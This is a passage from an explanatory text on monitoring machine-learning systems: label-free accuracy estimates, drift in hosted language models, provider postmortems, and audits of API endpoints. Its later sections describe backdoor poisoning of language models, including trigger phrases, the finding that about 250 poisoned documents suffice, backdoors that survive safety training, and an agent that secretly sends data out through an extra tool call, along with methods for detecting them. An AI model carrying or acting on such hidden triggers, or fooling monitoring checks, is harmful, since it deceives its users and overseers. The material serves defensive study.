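A simpler method estimates accuracy from the confidence that a classifier attaches to each answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use labelled test cases to set a confidence threshold. If a model got 10% of those cases wrong, they find the confidence level that 10% of them fall below, say 0.62. If 18% of new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.62, they estimate that the model is now 82% accurate. Simply averaging the confidence doesn't work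 well, because models are often too confident on unfamiliar data. Across a range of image and text datasets, the threshold estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Even an analyst with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by making assumptions that determine how the correct answers now depend on the inputs.

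The earlier example of a model that flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others shows the difficulty. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of all patients and is wrong about 11%. Later it flags 24%. If the model simply flags every cloudy X-ray, there are at least two explanations:

| What changed | Missed cases per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
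| Pneumonia is more common but looks the same | 40 | 80 | 12.0% |
| Cloudy X-rays are more common but mean the same | 18 | 127 | 14.5% |

The inputs and the model's confidence are identical in both rows, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one. A new disease that doesn't show on X-rays could make the true error rate even higher. Confidence-based estimates are useful for deciding when to collect labels, but they can't replace the labels.

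### Outcomes that the alert has changed

Labels can also mislead when staff act on the model's output. In the Michigan example, the sepsis alarm sounded for 1,876 of 10,000 patients. Of those 1,876 patients, 246 had sepsis, and the alarm missed another 164 who had it. Suppose early treatment had prevented sepsis in 82 of the 246. The records would then show only 164 true alerts. The measured PPV would fall from 13% to 9% and the measured sensitivity from 60% to 50%, because the alarm had helped patients. Monitoring that counts each prevented case as a false alarm might lead the hospital to switch the alarm off.

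Retraining on these records could make matters worse, since the new model would learn that patients similar to the 82 are at low risk. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, says monitoring should cover such feedback loops.

The hospital could measure the effect by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but doctors would find that hard to justify for sepsis. It should at least record every alert and what staff did next, and keep the results of any silent run as a baseline. Comparing treated and untreated patients gives weaker evidence than a random comparison, because staff tend to treat the patients who look sickest.

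### Delay, false alarms and the cost of labels

With the betting score, the number of labelled cases needed is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average growth per case of the score's logarithm. The table applies this to the score designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, assuming the change happens at the start.

| Limit on chance of ever raising a false alarm | Cases if error rate is 10% | Cases if error rate is 20% |
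|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 31 |
| 1% | 223 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 334 | 72 |

Cutting the false-alarm limit by a factor of 50 requires only 2.3 times as many labels. The size of the change in error rate matters more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that its method's expected delay shrinks as the increase in error grows. Monitoring rare errors this way requires many labels. A score designed to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% needs about 7,700 labelled cases at the 5% limit, because it still takes about 15 errors to trigger the alarm.

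The delay depends on how many cases staff label each week. If a model handles 1,000 cases a week and staff check 20, collecting 145 labels takes just over seven weeks. During that time, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% causes about 360 extra errors. Checking 50 cases a week would reduce this to about 145 extra errors. A hospital can set its labelling budget by comparing the cost of 30 more checks a week with the harm from about 215 more errors.

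In practice, monitoring is usually less systematic. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often set rules by personal judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record them only in chat messages or private notes. Poorly chosen thresholds cause alert fatigue. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and note that organisations often use drift as a proxy for performance because they lack labels. They also cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in health care. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most common practice for applications built on language models is to score outputs, often with another language model as the judge.

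The experiments above replayed stored or simulated data, so they show little about how staff would cope with these alarms in daily work. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) states that nobody had yet applied the sequential methods to assessing evidence for AI governance.

The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the drift detector raises an alert. If the shop has run a campaign aimed at older customers, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the input, someone has to repair it. To find out which happened, the engineer has to check the marketing calendar, the error logs and market news.

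## Hosted language models that change without notice

Customers of a hosted model can't look for the cause of an alarm in its error logs and recent updates, as an engineer who runs a model can. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and customers' software only sends requests through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. If the provider retrains the model, compresses it to save money, rewrites its system prompt or introduces a bug, customers see at most that the text is different.

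### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on eight tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code | Ran and passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Same code, extra text removed | Ran and passed | 52% | 70% |
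| Medical exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions, through an agent | Exactly correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the first version of the paper showed changed behaviour, not lost ability, though many readers had taken it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The June model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, but that version had not checked whether the code was otherwise correct. All 500 numbers in its maths test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

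Half the numbers in the revised paper are composite, yet GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. The likely reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as the March model, so that score doesn't prove that GPT-4 could ever test for primes. The June model clearly stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

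The distinction matters little to a company whose software depended on the old behaviour. A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. As many as 8% could have gone from right to wrong, while 4% went from wrong to right. A clinic that had checked the March model's answers to its most common questions would have had to check them again.

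Both versions had names, and customers could choose between them for a time, so this was not an unannounced change. The next cases were.

### Three faults in August 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, and described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

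| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Most probable next word sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

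Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the first fault, which initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share peaked at 0.18% for requests made through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% for those made through Google's.

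The compiler bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August, believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. Whether this bug appeared depended on how many requests a server was handling at once, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

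Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that makes an error and then corrects it gets full marks on a benchmark that grades only the final answer, even though the user has to wait and read through the error and its correction.

Users' reports revealed the problem, but they were hard to interpret. Early complaints looked like the usual ones, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's routine traffic change. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. They protect customers by limiting when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, but this kept engineers from the examples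 they needed to reproduce the bugs. According to the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes. The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty routine with an exact one that is slightly slower, and planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It did not report how small a fault the new tests can detect.

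### Complaints about coding agents

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team found no single large fault behind several weeks of complaints. The team did find that Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware, which they removed, and that a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were running so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and tests confirmed that repeated summaries made it less accurate. Users had also connected more outside tools to it. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have been data drift, meaning that people were using the same model under harder conditions.

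In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It explained the change in the product, but reversed it on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
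- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. This made Claude's coding worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

None of this affected the API. A customer who tested Claude through the API every day would have seen steady results while colleagues using Claude Code got worse ones. An organisation has to test the product its staff use, with the same settings.

The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The memory bug had got past human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees were using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on each model for every change to the system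 prompt, and gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of the decline without access to Anthropic's systems. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but InfoQ considers the symptoms she reported a close match to that account. Session logs are useful because they record how an agent works, which can deteriorate before its final answers do.

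### How many prompts a reference set needs

An outsider can also check a hosted model with a reference set, a fixed set of test inputs that a customer re-runs on a schedule. The difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂. To detect this at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real), each of two independent runs needs about

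n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, about the size of the drop that Anthropic's broader tests found, this is

7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Prompts needed in each run | Chance that 500 prompts detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 14,750 | 7% |
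| 87% | 1,770 | 32% |
| 85% | 680 | 67% |
| 80% | 200 | 99% |

A 500-prompt check will therefore miss a three-point fall about two-thirds of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against a change of that size.

The formula assumes that the two runs are independent, as when each uses newly drawn prompts. Repeating the same prompts requires fewer of them, because a prompt that was easy last month is usually easy this month, and the analyst can look only at those whose result changed. If 4% of prompts go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the net loss of three points. But an update can change many answers in both directions, as the medical exam showed. If 7.5% go from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right, the net loss is the same, but detecting it takes about 1,040 prompts.

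Faults that affect few requests are almost impossible to find this way. Suppose accuracy on Anthropic's misrouted requests was 70% instead of 90% (the company published no such figure). In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, and detecting the drop would have required about 1,570 prompts per run. In early August, when 0.8% were misrouted, it would have fallen by only 0.16 points, and detection would have required more than half a million prompts per run.

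Running long tests frequently is also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day on a standard set of benchmarks, but stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

### Comparing samples of text

A customer can check whether a model has changed without knowing the correct answers to the prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects completions of the same prompts from two sources and tests whether they could have come from the same model. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, the method that detected the pandemic in chest X-rays, but measures the similarity of two texts by counting the positions where they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). For example, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1985" match in three of five positions.

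In simulations, the researchers compressed models, fine-tuned them or added watermarks, which are statistical patterns that identify text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and about ten completions of each, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median power of 77%. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which halves the precision of the model's numbers. The test is also less powerful when a service returns plain text instead of tokens, as commercial services often do. Even so, it detected every substitution of an entirely different model, and about three in four substitutions of a closely related one.

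Gao and colleagues audited four of Meta's Llama models at nine providers in summer 2024. Of 31 endpoints (each being one model offered by one provider), 11 gave output that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another model. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed that they altered their models in ways that affect the output. One of the two, Together AI, passed every test. The paper declares that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

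A difference in the text does not necessarily mean that a model is worse. On a set of coding problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. The test also needs a trustworthy reference. Meta publishes its models' weights, so an auditor can run the original model, but no customer can do that with Claude or GPT. Customers can compare the service only with its own earlier output, so the comparison will not reveal a fault that was present from the first day.

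*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on maths and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A reseller could serve the real model for some kinds of request and a cheaper one for the rest.

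### Watching a single token

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. They vary slightly from request to request because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers average them over several requests. If token i has an average log probability of aᵢ in the old sample and bᵢ in the new one, they calculate

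S = average of |aᵢ − bᵢ| over all tokens seen,

and get a p-value by shuffling the two samples, as with the X-rays.

The comparison used 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by as little as one step of fine-tuning. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method tells altered models from unaltered ones, and the costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
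|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals around the first and last scores overlap. Model Equality Testing did worse on this benchmark than in its own paper because many of the changes tested here were far smaller. The same team designed both the winning method and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

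The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes were in models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

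Only 23% of the endpoints reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the reply. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, but with these prompts small rounding differences decide between the two, so the reply alternates. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

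Three replies to one such prompt are not enough to show that the model has changed. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 chance of giving the same one all three times. With five prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. A customer who checked every hour would still get eight or nine false alarms a year, so it is sensible to wait for the change to persist.

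The method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, using five prompts and three replies to each. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a live trial, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

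The method found usable prompts on at most 78% of the 131 endpoints in a separate survey. It failed on two endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, so customers never see the first token. Providers can also obstruct such checks. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

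These methods also assume that nearly every request reaches the same system. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as in early August 2025, there is an 89% chance that none of 15 test requests would reach a faulty server. Like the drift detectors, these methods do not show whether the model has become better or worse. The cheap test is most useful as a trigger, with the customer running the full reference set when it finds a change.

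### Fixed versions, notices and contracts

Many providers let customers request a particular version of a model, which protects them from routine upgrades. In 2023, however, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. A customer who depends on an old version has to retest everything on the provider's schedule. Requesting a particular version also doesn't prevent changes to the servers, the rules for routing traffic or the product around the model, which is where all of Anthropic's faults occurred.

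A version name also doesn't guarantee which model answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that OpenAI may send requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI first showed notices of the switch in a test version of Codex and promised to add them to its other software within days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers ran Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it misclassified some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through a task. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the response did not, so software that stored only responses would have credited the answers to the wrong model.

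Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic also deliberately made Fable 5 less effective for some AI research without telling users when this happened. The policy was in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, but Willison (2026) describes it as tucked away. After protests in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. A reference set of general questions would not have triggered any of these filters, so customers should include requests like their own, especially ones that a filter might mistake for dangerous.

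During the GPT-4 dispute, Willison (2023) complained that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". Notices have improved since. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it promised to announce even subtle updates, and outsiders used Together AI's changelog to confirm a change they had detected. But notices only help customers who read them, and they can't cover faults the provider hasn't noticed.

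A contract could go further by requiring the provider to give notice before replacing a model, keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one, and record in each response which model and settings produced it. It should also require the provider to investigate when a customer's test finds a change, since otherwise the customer may get the reply that Nebius gave the researchers. Such terms are hard to enforce without evidence, and a statistical test can't show whether an upgrade, a bug or an intruder caused the change.

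Cryptography could in principle provide better evidence by proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite one system that takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for most uses, and another that needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. An organisation that cannot accept unannounced changes can instead download a model and run it on its own computers, where only its own staff can change it. Few can afford to do this with the largest models, and Gao and colleagues note that most users of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have to rely on somebody else's servers.

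## Poisoned models that score normally

An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids unannounced updates, but someone may have tampered with the model before the download. An attacker who poisons the training data can give a model a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Anyone who knows the trigger can set off the behaviour, while the model looks normal to everyone else.

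Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a backdoor need not lower a model's test score. If a customer pays a malicious firm to train a neural network, the firm could deliver one that has state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's own validation samples but misbehaves on inputs the firm chooses. They first demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits.

### Why a random test misses the trigger

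Suppose the trigger is as rare as the input that got the fraudulent transfer approved in the earlier example, one in a million. Even if the model gets every such input wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. The chance that a random test of n inputs contains the trigger at all is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

which is about 1% for n = 10,000. To have a 95% chance, a tester would need about 3 million inputs with known answers. The trigger would turn up about three times among them, and if the model's ordinary error rate is 5%, those three errors would be mixed in with 150,000 others.

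Even one in a million is optimistic, because an attacker can pick a string that no ordinary user would ever type. Trying every string isn't feasible either. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. At a million attempts a second, trying every sequence of three tokens would take about a year, and trying every sequence of five would take about a billion years.

### How much poison it takes

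Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Large models seemed fairly safe because that would be a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

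The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more clean data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

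The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had become noticeably worse.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all of them with 250. The table shows results for 250 documents, which together contain about 420,000 tokens. The perplexity figures are approximate and come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

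| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as were enough here.

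The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. In all three cases, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

Souly and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks would reveal a backdoor. They poisoned a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with the clean original on eight standard tests. No score differed by more than one percentage point, and the average difference was 0.04 points, so a buyer comparing the scores would have had no reason to suspect anything. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the clean model's published score already differed by 1.5 points from the researchers' own rerun.

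### What the study leaves open

The researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a model in use. They don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for models with many more than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. According to Anthropic, earlier work found such behaviour harder to implant than gibberish.

It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted early would survive the rest of a model's training. In the researchers' tests, up to 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they directly targeted the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so well. Souly and colleagues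 also cite earlier experiments at Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the model. It adds that getting any text into the training data was always harder for attackers than producing enough of it. That is a fair point about a closely guarded dataset, but it is less reassuring for data taken from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical training set, well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

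### Examining the weights

The largest effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Its organisers gave research teams collections of clean and poisoned models and tested the teams' detectors on unseen models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

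Weight analysis uses only the model's parameters, or weights, and needs no inputs. The analyst calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and trains a classifier on them to tell poisoned models from clean ones. In most rounds, one team's detector processed all the models in less than an hour. The table gives that detector's AUROC.

| Task of the models | AUROC |
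|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The results are good overall, but the last malware round shows that a detector can do very well on one kind of task twice and then do much worse on it. The detector also sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.

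Weight analysis also needs models labelled as clean or poisoned, which few buyers have. It works less well on larger models, where many changes, each too small to stand out, can add up to a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models.

The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially as the models grew. However, models can develop backdoor-like weaknesses without an attacker. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Finding such a shortcut does not show that anyone tampered with the model, but the shortcut is still worth fixing because an opponent could exploit it.

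The teams also tried to remove backdoors without damaging the model. They could weaken the backdoors but could not be sure that a model was clean afterwards. A buyer whose scanner finds a backdoor would therefore do better to reject the model than to repair it.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

A language model has too many possible triggers for a blind search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training text. The team, from Microsoft, found that poisoned models recite their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

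1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these contain poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the model's output less varied and very different from its usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token influences the others.
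4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It had a higher detection rate than two earlier scanners in every model family where the researchers compared them, even though they had given one of the two exact information about what the backdoor did.

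Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 models would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The rate matters because poisoned models are presumably rare. Suppose a public repository has 10,000 models, of which ten are poisoned, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would find about nine of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 8%. That is lower than for the sepsis alarm at Michigan, but these alarms are easier to check because each comes with a suspected trigger that an engineer can test.

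Defenders can run the search without knowing the trigger or what it does, but the last step depends on what they are looking for. To detect insecure code, the researchers ran programs the model wrote through software that looks for security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require a different check, which someone would have to think of in advance.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, while other triggers depend on context.

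Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", already knowing what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to a trigger rather than the trigger itself. When the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method's top results were phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to infer its own trigger and output it.

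### Catching a backdoor in action

A defender can also wait for someone to use the trigger and detect its effect inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. Some of those probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting text that did not contain the trigger.

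An unknown backdoor may look different inside the model from one that researchers planted, so 0.99 is probably optimistic for real use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but it used known triggers to find the right internal features. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily have disabled the backdoor.

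A defender can monitor an agent's actions instead of its activations. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a poisoned agent that gave users the same answer with or without the trigger, but when triggered also made one extra tool call that sent data to an outsider. A reviewer who graded only the answers would have found nothing wrong. Software that checks each tool call doesn't need the model's weights or training data, so customers could also use it with hosted models if they can see the agent's tool calls.

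### Screening the training data

Developers can try to filter out poisoned documents before training. In Souly and colleagues' study, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained about 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, assuming clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents would flag about 155,000 of them, or 620 for every poisoned one.

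A developer doesn't have to investigate each flagged document, as a nurse must with each sepsis alert, because deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the data. The filter can also miss some poisoned documents, since removing 150 of the 250 would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker could add more documents, but records of where each document came from can make that harder.

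Recognising the poison is harder. A filter for unpredictable text might catch gibberish, but ordinary web pages also contain plenty of odd text. In other attacks, the poisoned examples look harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that even training a model on such examples may not reveal the danger.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to reply only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its continuations contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, and it never replied in German to ordinary questions, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. But when they added 100,000 lists to the training data, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael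 and to none of the others.

Extra training time does not explain the difference. The model still gave no German replies when the researchers trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it replied in German at most 4% of the time.

To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model, which can be reduced to

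tendency to reply in German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael),

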